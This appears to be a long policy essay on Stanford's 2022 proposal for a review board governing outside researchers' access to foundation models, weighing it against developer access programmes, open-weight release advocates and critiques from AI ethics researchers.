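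The chairs might have had the hardest job, because they would have had to find reviewers for every proposal, follow the discussion and write the recommendation. With 500 proposals a year, two chairs would each have had to finish about one every working day. Liang and colleagues favoured "starting small". A board that began with one developer and a few dozen proposals would have been manageable, but it would have produced fewer decisions from which norms could emerge.

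### What the authors left undecided

Liang and colleagues presented the board as a sketch that would need experiments and wider discussion. They did not say how large it should be, who would appoint its members, how long they would serve or who would fund it. Anderljung and colleagues, who quote the Stanford post on the need for examiners from many backgrounds, argue that developers should give up some control over choosing and paying outside examiners, because a company with that control can press for friendly treatment. Developers were the obvious source of money for the board, so it could have faced this problem, and doubts about its legitimacy, from the start.

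The choice of chairs would have mattered even more than the choice of members. The chairs would have picked the reviewers and turned their opinions into a recommendation, and the authors did not say what should happen when reviewers disagreed. In the invented case, a chair who believed that researchers should have their own copies of models could have chosen two reviewers who agreed and recommended releasing the weights.

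The proposal contained no rules on conflicts of interest. It deliberately gave the developer a part in reviewing requests to study its own model, but other members could have had conflicts too. An employee of a rival company might learn about an unreleased model, and an academic might hope for access to the same model the following year. Even without such interests, reviewers may hesitate to criticise people they know. The Stanford grant panel dealt with this by keeping its first comments anonymous and having its chairs handle later correspondence, as Bernstein and colleagues explain.

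It was also unclear who counted as a researcher. In *How to apply*, the instructions for its 2023 call, Microsoft Research required each project's head to be a full-time university faculty member. Under that rule, a volunteer at EleutherAI without such a post could not have led an application. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) points out that definitions based on research organisations can exclude people at groups that also campaign, who are often the ones studying social effects.

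The Stanford proposal set no deadlines, whereas Microsoft promised answers ten days after its deadline. Without deadlines, a developer could have deferred a board-approved proposal indefinitely to avoid rejecting it publicly, which could have weakened the Stanford proposal's rule on openness. Liang and colleagues also did not say whether a developer that joined could keep giving its models to partners it chose itself without telling the board.

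A researcher whose application failed would have had nowhere to appeal, whether the board had advised against it or the developer had overruled the board. Two years later, a study of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, found a related problem. Few had an adequate appeals process for researchers whose accounts the company had suspended for testing its models. The study, by Harrington and Vermeulen, recommended fast appeals and asked policymakers to create an access programme with an independent mediator.

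Finally, the proposal did not specify who would be liable if something went wrong. If the developer in the invented case had sent the university the weights and somebody had stolen them, responsibility could have fallen on the university for storing the copy, the developer for providing it, or the board for recommending that it do so. Board members might reasonably have wanted legal protection before recommending the release of a model's weights. Without it, they might have preferred hosted access even for research that needed the weights themselves.

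## The developers' position: the lab keeps the decision

If a university received a model's weights on the board's advice and somebody stole them, the developer would probably bear most of the consequences, because customers, regulators and courts would turn to it first. A developer can reasonably argue that it should decide whether to release the weights, since it would have to answer for the decision.

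Liang and colleagues had already given the developer the last word, so legal and security risk is an argument only against a board with binding powers. A developer that opposed even an advisory board needed a different argument. It could have objected to making its departures from the board's advice public, because a company cannot always publish its reasons for refusing an applicant. Its security staff may have traced earlier abuse to the applicant's account, or found an unrepaired hole in the system that hosts outside researchers. Without those reasons, the refusal would look arbitrary to outsiders. The company's lawyers might worry more about the opposite case, in which the company allows a study against the board's advice and somebody gets hurt, because anyone suing the company would cite the board's recommendation first.

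The developer can also claim to know the most about misuse. Liang acknowledged this on the CS224U Podcast, where he described his centre as working "under veil" when it came to actual harms. A company that runs an API can see what people ask its model to do, which safeguards fail and which banned users come back. A reviewer who has only a three-page proposal sees none of this. Liang wanted companies to disclose more so that others could also make well-informed decisions. The developer's own reviewer could also have told the other reviewers what the company knew, if the company was willing to share that with people who might work for a rival.

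Developers also bear the cost of computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now offers scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, so a board that recommended a hundred full awards would commit the company to $5 million at list prices. Reviewers who spend someone else's money have little reason to be frugal. But this only justifies letting the company set the total budget, and outsiders could still rank the applicants.

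A developer also has the most to lose from a study showing, for example, that its model outputs people's phone numbers. Although it knows enough about misuse to be a good judge of which studies are dangerous, this conflict of interest makes it a poor judge of which are important. How much this matters depends on whether companies reject critical research when they decide alone.

### What developers said about the board

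The proposal ends by thanking 23 people for their feedback. At least eight worked for large developers: Miles Brundage at OpenAI, Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli at Anthropic, Jeff Dean at Google, Iason Gabriel and Laura Weidinger at DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Susan Zhang at Meta. Liang and colleagues did not say what any of them thought. Some may have opposed the whole idea, and they were not necessarily speaking for their employers. The list shows that people at six developers, some of them senior, knew about the board from the start.

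Clark wrote a newsletter about AI research and policy, where he could have commented on the proposal. Neither *Import AI 299* nor any of the four issues before it, which covered that spring and summer, mentions it. He had discussed release in issue 294, but in response to Meta's announcement of OPT, not to Stanford. He called it "a big deal" that Meta would send researchers the weights, since they allow analysis that an API does not, but he warned that somebody might upload them to a file-sharing site. He did take an interest in outside scrutiny. In issue 297 he announced that he and researchers at Stanford were offering $71,000 in prizes for tools that help people audit AI systems already in use or openly available. Auditors would seldom need a board's help to get access to such systems.

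Later in 2022, Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, discussed wider access on a panel with Liang and a representative of the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. In their article about the panel, Horvitz and Tiwary agreed that university teams often could not afford to build or test the largest models. They did not mention the board. They invited academic labs that wanted to join Microsoft's programme to email the company.

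No developer is known to have publicly replied to the proposal or offered to join, though some may have commented elsewhere or responded privately. Some developers were willing to agree on common practices. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued a joint statement in June 2022 with CRFM's support, but it concerned deployment, not research access.

### Microsoft's programme, with and without a board

The board would have changed company practice less than its name suggests. In Microsoft's Turing Academic Program, which Stanford used as its template, the company already set the topics, considered researchers' projects, chose among them and provided the models. These correspond to four of the board's five steps. The board would have added an outside review between the application and the decision, and let the public see when the developer disagreed with the reviewers.

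Researchers in the programme worked closely with Microsoft, which listed seven of its own staff on the Swiss team's project alongside three people from the university. Horvitz and Tiwary add that participants received computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to run their experiments. University teams got excellent technical help, but a researcher who found something embarrassing would have been working alongside the model's owners.

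Microsoft did accept projects that were critical of language models. A team at Brown University tested whether slanted wording in a prompt, such as "claimed" instead of "said", changes what a model writes next, and published its results. The University of Washington's project summary, which Microsoft put on its website, described language models as producing toxic and false text so fluently that nobody could deploy them safely. Other projects were more directly useful to the company, including one at MIT on making large models cheaper to run.

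According to Microsoft, Liang led Stanford's project in the second phase. He planned to measure, among other things, how well models cope with different dialects, how much they memorise and how readily they could spread disinformation. The project contributed to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a wide-ranging set of tests. It is good evidence for the developers' side that Liang, the proposal's lead author, got access for critical research from a company that made its own decisions about access.

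Microsoft's programme would be better evidence if the rejected applications were public. Microsoft listed only the projects it accepted, so outsiders cannot tell whether harsher critics applied and, if so, whether it rejected them. Its partners in the first phase were all well-known universities, and it described the programme as one for "leading academics". A team from a small college or a campaign group might have fared differently.

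### What the companies offer in 2026

Microsoft has since ended the Turing programme and its successor, *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, through which academics used models hosted on Azure. In 2023, academics had 19 days to respond to the call for proposals, and Microsoft Research limited them to the uses it had already approved for OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft's current scheme, *Agentic AI Research and Innovation*, consists of 12 university projects on AI agents, each paired with a named Microsoft researcher.

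The Microsoft Research Fellowship's application is much like the one Stanford suggested. Candidates write up to three pages on one of the company's research challenges. But Microsoft's own researchers and their collaborators on each challenge judge the applications, and Microsoft gives no individual feedback. The winners' universities receive money but no access to a model.

At OpenAI, the process for researchers who want to study its models has four steps:

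1. OpenAI publishes a list of topics, which includes misuse, fairness and the question of how models work internally.
2. A researcher applies online at any time of year. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research.
3. Four times a year, OpenAI checks whether the proposals suit its priorities and whether the applicants are who they say they are.
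4. It emails its decision, and successful applicants receive up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after a year.

OpenAI gives these credits only for models that are already available to the public. It also invites research on how models work "mechanistically", although an API does not ordinarily give access to a model's internal calculations. A board reviewer who asked what access the work needed would probably have noticed the mismatch.

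Anthropic began more informally, first giving selected safety researchers access in 2022, before Claude was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. In 2024, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* asked applicants for two or three sentences about their plans and links to their profiles and earlier work, and promised a response within a few business days. A board with three reviewers per proposal could not have matched that speed. But Anthropic would have learned more about the applicant's record than about the study, and a newcomer would have had little to send.

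Its AI for Science programme is more formal. Anthropic reviews applications monthly for scientific merit, likely impact and technical feasibility, and screens them for biological research that could enable harm. The help page gives a limit of $20,000 in credits for six months, but a newer announcement, *Expanding support for scientists*, raises the limit to $50,000 per project. Anthropic doesn't reply individually to applicants it turns down because there are too many.

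Google runs the Gemini Academic Program, which was still open in June 2026, according to a copy of its page at Tech Dev Notes (2026). The rules in Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* (2025) limit it to people at academic institutions. Google reviews applications monthly and may grant or remove access and credits at its discretion. In 2026 an applicant who had found no way to check on an application asked on Google's developer forum whether the company sends any confirmation (*How Can I Follow Up on a Gemini Academic Program Application?*). One person's experience is weak evidence about the whole programme, but applicants to the board Stanford proposed could have written to its chairs.

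| Programme | Who may apply | Who judges | What a successful applicant gets | What a rejected applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | OpenAI, every three months | Up to $1,000 in credits | An email |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers, mainly at research institutions | Anthropic, monthly | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | No individual reply |
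| Google Gemini Academic Program | Academic researchers | Google, monthly | API access and credits | Unclear |
| Microsoft Research Fellowship | Doctoral students and faculty | Microsoft researchers and collaborators | Money for the university | Notice, without feedback |
| Stanford's review board (never built) | Researchers | Board members advise, developer decides | Whatever form of access the study needs | A decision, with any departure from the advice made public |

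None of the four companies appears to publish its refusals or the reasons for them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies turn critics away. Outsiders could not tell this about Microsoft's programme in 2022 either.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also started much larger schemes for scientists who want to use AI in their work. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* mentions uses such as preparing grant applications and testing hypotheses. Anthropic is offering 10,000 places, free at the standard level and $15 a month for heavier use. The Stanford proposal was for researchers who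 want to find out what is wrong with a model, rather than for those who use one as a tool, such as a biologist planning an experiment.

### Cheaper access and special access

The credit programmes mostly determine who pays, because anyone in a supported country can buy the same access. An applicant Anthropic turns down can open an account the same day, so a refusal is less serious than it would have been in Microsoft's programme, where the models were in private preview. This also weakens the case for an elaborate review, since three reviewers and a public recommendation would be a lot of work for $1,000 in credits.

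OpenAI and Anthropic both hold researchers approved for credits to their ordinary usage policies. Anthropic says this includes people who provoke a model into misbehaving to study its safeguards, and that its staff will act if an account's prompts break the rules too often. The company has a practical reason, since an exemption for researchers would attract people pretending to be researchers. But a safety researcher approved for credits can still lose the account halfway through a study. Under the Stanford plan, the researcher and the reviewers could have agreed beforehand on what the study would involve, and the developer would have known what it was approving.

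Researchers also cannot buy access to unreleased models. Anthropic reserves these for what it calls a very limited number of partners that test models before launch, and scientists cannot request them through its credit programme. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and METR, an independent evaluator, among the organisations that have tested its models. In the terms of the 2022 proposal, unreleased models have stayed in the inner ring, among partners the developer already knows. Public applications, which the board would have reviewed, now bring mostly discounts.

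Biology is a partial exception. Anthropic's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, because the answers could help people do harm as well as make medicines. Biologists and chemists have to use its Opus models instead. Anthropic says in its 2026 announcement that it is working with the US government on a programme that lets life scientists use its Mythos models, and that the first participants have enrolled.

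That arrangement is closer to the Stanford idea than the credit programmes are, because an outside body is helping to design access for specialists who do risky work. Anthropic's partner is a government, which can bring intelligence about weapons and legal authority that a panel of academics would lack. Anthropic has not said who makes the final decision on each applicant.

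## The open-release position: make models available to everyone

In all of these programmes, somebody decides who may study a model. Advocates of open release wanted researchers to start work without asking permission, so they put the weights online, often with the code and training data.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Yacine Jernite and Douwe Kiela of Hugging Face, whose organisations released models openly, gave Liang and colleagues feedback on the proposal. Liang and colleagues thanked them but did not say whether the three agreed with it. Biderman does not seem to have replied publicly, and an article on release that Jernite wrote with others six weeks later does not mention the board. This section therefore draws on what advocates of open release said about models in general.

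### Studying models while they are still harmless

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to copy GPT-3 in the open. Its co-founder Connor Leahy gave the reasons in EleutherAI's 2021 *Why Release a Large Language Model*. He argued that future models, built like GPT-3 but much larger, might be dangerous, and that nobody understood them well enough to know how or when. Some abilities appear only in large models, and interpretability research requires the model itself. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so Leahy was confident that models of its size were not catastrophically dangerous. He concluded that researchers should get access to such models now and use the time to prepare.

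GPT-3's record is weak evidence of what people would do with an unmonitored copy of the model, because the public had used it only through OpenAI's monitored API.

Leahy also doubted that secrecy made people much safer. He thought OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published its paper on GPT-3, because readers learned that a simple design would work if they spent enough on it. He expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to do nearly all the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them. He gave no calculation for either percentage. Liang and colleagues accepted part of his argument and cited him for their own point about detailed papers.

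Withholding weights delayed people without much money, who include most academics as well as most criminals. Leahy reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing could build a model like GPT-3, just about anyone could. But about two years after GPT-3 appeared, when Meta offered researchers the weights of a model as large, the volunteers had reached only about a ninth of that size.

Black and colleagues also argued that a company or government rich enough to train a language model was far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual was. They pointed out that the people who thought these models too risky to release were not proposing to stop using them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 essay published by the research group fast.ai, goes further and warns that if only rich organisations and thieves have the best models, those groups could become more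 powerful than any state.

Black and colleagues compared one company with one person, whereas public release gives a model to many people at once. Still, their point shows something odd about the Stanford board, which would have required an ethics statement from a university team but nothing from the developer about its own products.

However, Bucknall and Trager found that some safety research doesn't need model weights. When a study did need them, the Stanford board could have recommended giving them to the researchers. To justify giving weights to everyone, advocates of open release also had to show that nobody can pick the right researchers in advance.

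### Researchers an application would miss

EleutherAI's members were good evidence for this. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early group as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join its chat server, read the discussions and offer to help. Some newcomers with little computer science and no research experience became core contributors or led projects within weeks, though the paper offers this only as anecdote. These newcomers would have had no publications to link to on Meta's form for OPT-175B.

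The Stanford board would not have asked applicants for publications, but early results from smaller models would have strengthened a proposal. If a study needs model weights, a beginner can get those results only if someone has already released a smaller model. The application process would therefore have depended partly on open releases by EleutherAI and others.

BigScience's BLOOM was a multilingual model. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) wanted the communities who speak its languages to be able to examine it, regardless of where they lived, what credentials they had or who employed them.

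Applicants also have to fit someone else's idea of useful research. According to Meta AI, the people who asked for OPT-175B wanted to prove theorems, design proteins, compress data and analyse clinical records, among other things. A call for research on bias and safety would have attracted few of them. But hardly any of the uses Meta listed involved looking for faults in the model, and enabling that work was close to EleutherAI's main reason for releasing models publicly.

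A company that grants access can also end it. *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman's statement to a US Senate forum in late 2023, gives the example of Baldur, a model for formal reasoning that Google built with several academics. The academics lost access when the project finished. Governments can interrupt access too. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) reports that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. An outsider halfway through a study of either would have had to stop. Nobody can withdraw weights from a researcher's own computer, which makes them well suited to long studies but also makes people worry about releasing them.

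Biderman objected to a world in which only AI companies and the auditors they approve can inspect widely used systems. She had told Tech Brew (2021) that industry control of research leads to "doctors endorsing cigarettes in the 50s". EleutherAI likewise rejects leaving decisions about AI to the employees of a few companies that develop it for profit. Liang and colleagues shared that concern, but they wanted to include more people in deliberation about the models, whereas EleutherAI wanted to give more people access to the models themselves.

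The board would have addressed only part of Biderman's objection. Outsiders would have reviewed each application, but studying the model would have remained a privilege that the company could refuse. Few people object to laboratories needing permission to keep anthrax, so whether this restriction is wrong depends on how dangerous the model is.

### Results that others can check

Joelle Pineau, who helped lead Meta AI, defended open release by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. When Meta announced OPT, she said that letting others scrutinise one's work is an important part of research. Slator's *Meta open sources its latest large language model* reports that she acknowledged a "non-zero risk" of harm, but thought that withholding a model just because it could be dangerous was "not a research mindset". At a workshop the following year, described in Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible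 Open Foundation Models* (2023), she added that developers hold themselves to a higher standard when outsiders can inspect their work.

Earlier researchers had reported that a model does no better on exam-style questions after seeing a few worked examples, but they had tested only GPT-3. Black and colleagues found that several open models improved substantially with five examples, so the earlier result may have been specific to GPT-3. They could not afford to run the five-example test on GPT-3 themselves, and they had to estimate the sizes of the models behind OpenAI's API because the company had not confirmed them.

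The Stanford board could have helped a research team get free use of GPT-3 for its test. But any team that wanted to rerun the test would have had to apply too, and reviewers who score proposals for importance might not have rated a replication highly. With a public model, researchers can check an old result without first persuading a reviewer that it is worth checking.

Meta was more cautious in practice than Pineau's argument suggested, since researchers had to apply for access to the largest OPT model. Meta AI also hoped that OPT would help researchers "collectively design responsible release strategies", which is close to what the Stanford authors called for two weeks later.

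Published weights are of little use to a researcher who cannot run them. *GPT-Free* reports that Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence said he would love to use OPT-175B, but that few research laboratories had the equipment. Black and colleagues conceded that wide access to models also requires wide access to computing, and invited researchers without it to contact them. Under the Stanford plan, a developer could have let approved applicants work on its own machines, which might have helped a small university more than freely downloadable weights.

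### Open to anyone, but not for every use

BigScience wanted anyone to be able to download BLOOM, but it also wanted to restrict how people used it. Jernite and colleagues explain that the project first considered a non-commercial licence, as Meta had chosen for OPT, but dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with the risk of harm. For example, a free app that gives bad medical advice can hurt as many people as a paid one. BigScience instead wrote a licence that lists forbidden uses.

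The Stanford board would have asked about a researcher's plans before the developer provided access. BigScience released BLOOM without choosing who could study it, but restricted how the model could be used and reserved the right to act against anyone who broke the terms. It can act only if it learns of a violation, and it cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor concede that restrictions in a licence may not be enough to prevent misuse, and they leave it to the licensor to decide whether and how to enforce them.

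Users could at least read the BLOOM license's rules in advance and object to them. When Jernite invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a user raised "a serious concern" about a clause on generating and spreading content. Applicants to the Stanford board would have had to infer its rules from earlier decisions.

### Whether a model that is safe to publish now will stay the exception

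Liang and colleagues replied to advocates of open release that even if publishing every model was acceptable in 2022, it might not remain so.

Leahy had already accepted this. He wrote that EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and he did not say at what size in between he would stop releasing models. On the CS224U Podcast, Liang called parameter count a poor measure of a model's ability. His example was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was smaller than GPT-3 but more capable because DeepMind had trained it for longer.

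Both sides therefore expected a future model that developers should keep private, and the question was whether to set up an institution before it arrived. The Stanford authors' reply is a good reason to do so, since a group of volunteers may not notice that it has built such a model and cannot undo a release. But the proposed board would not have been that institution, because it would have reviewed only applications. The reply also supports Leahy's case for publishing in the meantime so that researchers can prepare.

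Leahy's own history shows that norms can influence someone no board oversees. In 2019 he copied the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding, and planned to publish it. According to Lawfare, he changed his mind to help establish responsible norms for release. Two years later he was arguing for publishing much larger models, which shows that a norm resting on one person's judgement can change as quickly as that person's views.

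EleutherAI continued to rely on norms of this kind. Phang and colleagues admitted that they could not vet every conversation on an open server, and trusted members to handle dangerous information responsibly. By 2026 EleutherAI was also developing safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning of public models. It evidently takes misuse of public weights seriously, but it has kept building open models.

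At the 2023 workshop, Biderman argued that some developers had to be radically transparent, because many questions that matter for policy cannot otherwise be answered. She did not think every developer had to be fully transparent about everything. On that view, a review board could have handled requests for private models while EleutherAI published its own models.

### Liang's move towards open models

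When Meta announced OPT, Liang called it "an exciting step" and said that stronger forms of release let researchers tackle deeper questions, Slator reports. On the podcast, he said he hoped to avoid a future in which only a handful of organisations could build the most advanced models. But the 2022 proposal described a tension between openness and safety and called for developers to limit release accordingly.

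In November 2023, Liang called open models critical for AI safety in a Twitter thread. He was still interested in procedure, and around the same time he suggested in *Transparency for Foundation Models* a more democratic process for deciding which values models should follow. He wrote that the "integrity and legitimacy of the process" was what mattered. That December, he joined Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues in urging governments to consult the developers of open models before regulating them.

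By the autumn of 2024, Liang denied that openness and safety were in conflict. In Air Street Press's interview *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, he argued that researchers had used the weights of Meta's Llama models for safety work that might not otherwise have happened, that people can inspect open systems as they do the software that runs much of the internet, and that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He added that testers routinely got past the safety controls on closed models within hours. He saw little compelling evidence that open models had increased most risks of misuse beyond what existing technology allowed, though he said this could change.

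Only that last condition remains from the 2022 argument. Liang had once treated uncertainty about future models as a reason for immediate caution, but by 2024 he wanted evidence of harm before anyone restricted release. He did not mention the review board in the interview. He also had a commercial interest as a co-founder of Together AI, a cloud company for people who build with open models.

Liang argued that people who expect a catastrophe should not build models at all. This overlooks a middle position, since someone might accept a powerful model on a server its developer can monitor but object to thousands of copies that nobody can monitor. The 2022 proposal was written for readers with roughly that view.

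Liang had meanwhile adopted a stricter definition of open. He said Llama was an open-weight model but not an open-source one, because Meta had not released full information about its data and code, and he repeated the distinction in January 2025. It matters most for judging test results, because a researcher with only the weights may be unable to tell whether a model has learned a skill or memorised the answers. Liang and others had examined 30 major models and found that only nine had enough information available to tell whether the developer had trained them on the test questions. He pointed out that GPT-4 had solved every problem in a sample of older programming contests and none of the newer ones.

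Under the definition of open source that Liang quoted, people can use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission". Neither BLOOM's licence nor Meta's licence for OPT would meet this definition, and a board that reviews applications is even further from it. But the 2022 proposal had also listed training data, code and computing among the things researchers needed, so in this respect Liang was making an earlier point more forcefully.

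### Marin: reviewing experiments instead of applicants

In May 2025 Liang launched Marin, an open laboratory that builds foundation models. Marin shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes as the work happens, and invites anyone who believes in open science to take part. Each experiment has a page on GitHub, a code-sharing website, where contributors can register what they plan to try and others can comment.

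The Stanford board's reviewers would have considered whether a particular researcher should get a particular model, while Marin's reviewers consider whether an experiment is sound and worth running. If they reject an experiment, the person who suggested it still has the code and data and can run it elsewhere. Marin's review comments are public from the start, whereas the Stanford proposal left the board to decide whether to publish its reviews.

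Computing is still scarce, however. Marin trained its first large model, with 8 billion parameters, on chips from a Google programme for researchers, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Somebody has to decide which experiments get the chips, so a newcomer whose idea needs a lot of computing still needs approval to use the chips, though not to use a model.

Marin's reviewers also do not have to decide whether the public should get a finished model, because openness is the point of the project. The 32-billion-parameter model that followed has a licence that allows almost any use, according to its page from Marin. FriendliAI's *Marin 32B Base*, a copy of that page, says the model has had no safety tuning or evaluation. In 2022, Liang and colleagues wanted a model to pass a safety standard before the general public got it. Marin 32B probably added little danger,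 since people could already download comparable models, but nobody had tested it against such a standard.

When Marin began work on that model in June 2025, its team was down to one full-time engineer, with a few doctoral students advising when they had time. The Google Open Source Blog calls the model the best open-source base model at its release, though Google had an interest in showing what its chips could do.

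The project has since grown more ambitious. In May 2026, Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had trained a model with 129 billion parameters, which uses 16 billion of them at a time. Before training started, the team publicly predicted that the model would reach a loss of 2.252. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The finished model achieved a lower loss than predicted. The team published the prediction first so that it could not be quietly changed afterwards, which is much the same reason medical researchers register clinical trials.

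Marin is much larger than Liang expected in June 2022, when he thought his centre might train models of perhaps 20 billion parameters. It is still far smaller than the largest models that anyone can download. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 22 times as many as Marin. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute to which Liang's centre belongs, said in August 2026 that releasing weights without the training data is only "open distribution". He wants universities to build leading models themselves instead of having to study a company's model through an API. Until they can, Marin is little help to researchers who want to find faults in a private model, and they still have to ask its owner for access.

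## The ethics researchers' position: who convenes the board and whom it answers to

Several of the researchers best known for finding faults in language models had criticised CRFM nine months before it proposed the board. None seems to have replied publicly to the proposal, so their objections, and related ones from other ethics researchers, are criticisms of its premises.

Liang and colleagues cited Deborah Raji, who studies how outsiders can audit AI systems, on the need for outside scrutiny, and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru on the harm that careless deployment can do. But the 23 people they thanked for feedback don't include any of these three, or Margaret Mitchell or Meredith Whittaker, two other prominent critics. Liang and colleagues may have asked them and received no reply.

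### The dispute over CRFM's launch

Google fired Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. It later fired Mitchell, the other leader. CRFM invited both of them to its first workshop, in August 2021, along with Bender, a University of Washington linguist who had written the paper with them. Only Mitchell came, and she told the audience that her gut reaction had been to decline.

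Mitchell pointed to how alike the founding faculty of Stanford's AI institute had been. She did not think anyone had intended this, but she thought institutions exclude people precisely when no one there thinks about it. She was also uneasy about what Stanford might give up in return for the companies' computing power. She came because she respected many of the researchers, and she said the centre's report and workshop were more inclusive than the institute had been at its founding.

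Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, objected to the name "foundation models". In Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, she called it a rebrand that separated the models from earlier criticism, because people searching for the new term would not find the story of Gebru's dismissal. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, respected the Stanford researchers but thought the name and the new centre seemed like "flag planting", which might help with fundraising.

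Bommasani and Liang replied that autumn, accepting that the new name might obscure earlier criticism but arguing that it also made the criticism more serious, because a fault in a foundation affects everything built on it. They had chosen the name after weeks of debate and a tournament of candidate names in which everyone at the centre had a say. That was a fair way to choose a name for the centre's own use, but Stanford was proposing a term for the whole field.

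The board raised the same difficulty, because a few people at one university had drafted a procedure for a whole community. Liang and colleagues wanted its members to represent that community, but a board can include its critics only if they agree to join. Two of the three authors CRFM invited to a two-day workshop in 2021 stayed away. They might have been even less willing to spend years on a board that someone else had designed.

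However, Liang does not seem to have wanted Stanford to keep control. On the CS224U Podcast, he said that a mission as large as his centre's should not belong to Stanford alone and ought to be "governed in a much more decentralized way". The proposal also invited others to help settle the design. The invitation would have been more convincing if it had named a second institution to host the discussions, preferably one that had criticised Stanford.

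### Company money and academic independence

Mitchell's worry about computing power was part of a larger argument that Whittaker (2021) made in *The Steep Cost of Capture*. Whittaker compared the technology industry with the American military, which had once shaped academic research and punished dissenters. She argued that the industry's dominance of AI research now left its critics in a similarly treacherous position, both inside and outside universities. Modern AI depends on data and computing that a few companies own, so in Whittaker's view the field's reliance on it gives those companies power over society's institutions.

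She did not expect wider access to solve this. During the 2021 workshop she wrote on Twitter that sharing out the resources to build large models could also increase "the power of the few companies that gatekeep these resources". The board could have had the same effect, because a laboratory that has studied one company's model for three years needs that company's goodwill to continue for a fourth.

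CRFM had such ties itself. In *Year in Review 2022*, Wornow, Bhaskhar and colleagues thank Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Cohere, among other companies, for supporting the centre with funding, computing and API credits. The list also includes Together, which Liang co-founded. They do not say which company gave what, or how much. Some of this help is hard to avoid, because testing a private model requires either paying its owner or accepting free use of it.

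Potts raised the problem with Liang on the podcast. He said that technology companies fund his research and hire his students, and he worried that this affected what he was willing to say. Liang called it a "really good and tough question" and said the centre was independent because its purpose was research for the public good, although it preferred to work with companies constructively. Potts then proposed a test in which a company has invested heavily in a model and lets CRFM audit it, the centre finds the model unsafe beyond repair, and the company refuses to withdraw it. Liang agreed that this would test the centre's independence and said it would be interesting when it came up.

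The centre's researchers did show independence in some easier cases that year. Wornow and colleagues describe a study in which programmers using OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those working without it. Another study found that image generators amplify demographic stereotypes. OpenAI's support evidently did not stop researchers at the centre from publishing an unflattering result about Codex, though such a result harms a company much less than withdrawing a model.

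The 2022 proposal barred developers from dominating the board but did not limit how many members could have laboratories funded by developers, so a board made up entirely of professors with company grants would have satisfied the rule. The proposal also required that a developer's departures from the board's advice be made public. This would have helped, because the chairs would not have had to decide each time whether to embarrass a sponsor. But it would not have exposed a chair who softened the advice beforehand, since there would then have been no departure to make public.

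The board also would not have helped with what happened at Google. Gebru and Mitchell needed protection from their employer more than they needed access to models. They already worked inside a company that built large models, and their paper reviewed published research instead of reporting experiments on a private model.

### Whether anyone should build the model

The paper that led to Gebru's dismissal is about decisions developers make long before a researcher applies for access. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) ask how big a language model can be before it is too big. They recommend that developers first weigh the environmental impact and financial cost, and check before starting work whether the planned model serves the people it will affect.

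Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is roughly 57 years of emissions for the average person, who is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. This was an extreme case. Training a single copy of BERT, a much smaller model than GPT-3, took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues are also concerned about who is harmed. People in the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, while developers build ever larger models for English and none of that size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

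Their other main concern was training data. They argued that text from the internet overrepresents the views of people who already have power, and that a developer who collects too much of it can no longer tell what it contains. They wanted developers to budget for documentation from the start and to make datasets no larger than they could document.

The board would have faced these questions too late. A developer's call for proposals would have listed existing models, so the developer would have used the energy and collected the data before the first application arrived. During the 2021 workshop, Bender asked on Twitter whether "don't" was a possible answer. The board could have given that answer only to researchers. A member who thought a model should never have been built could have voted against a study of it, but the developer would still have had the model, and outsiders would have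 known less about it.

The one exception would have been a university team that asked a developer for enough computing power to train a new model. Reviewers could have asked that team about energy, data and purpose before it trained its fairly small model, but they would not have put these questions to the company that had built the large one.

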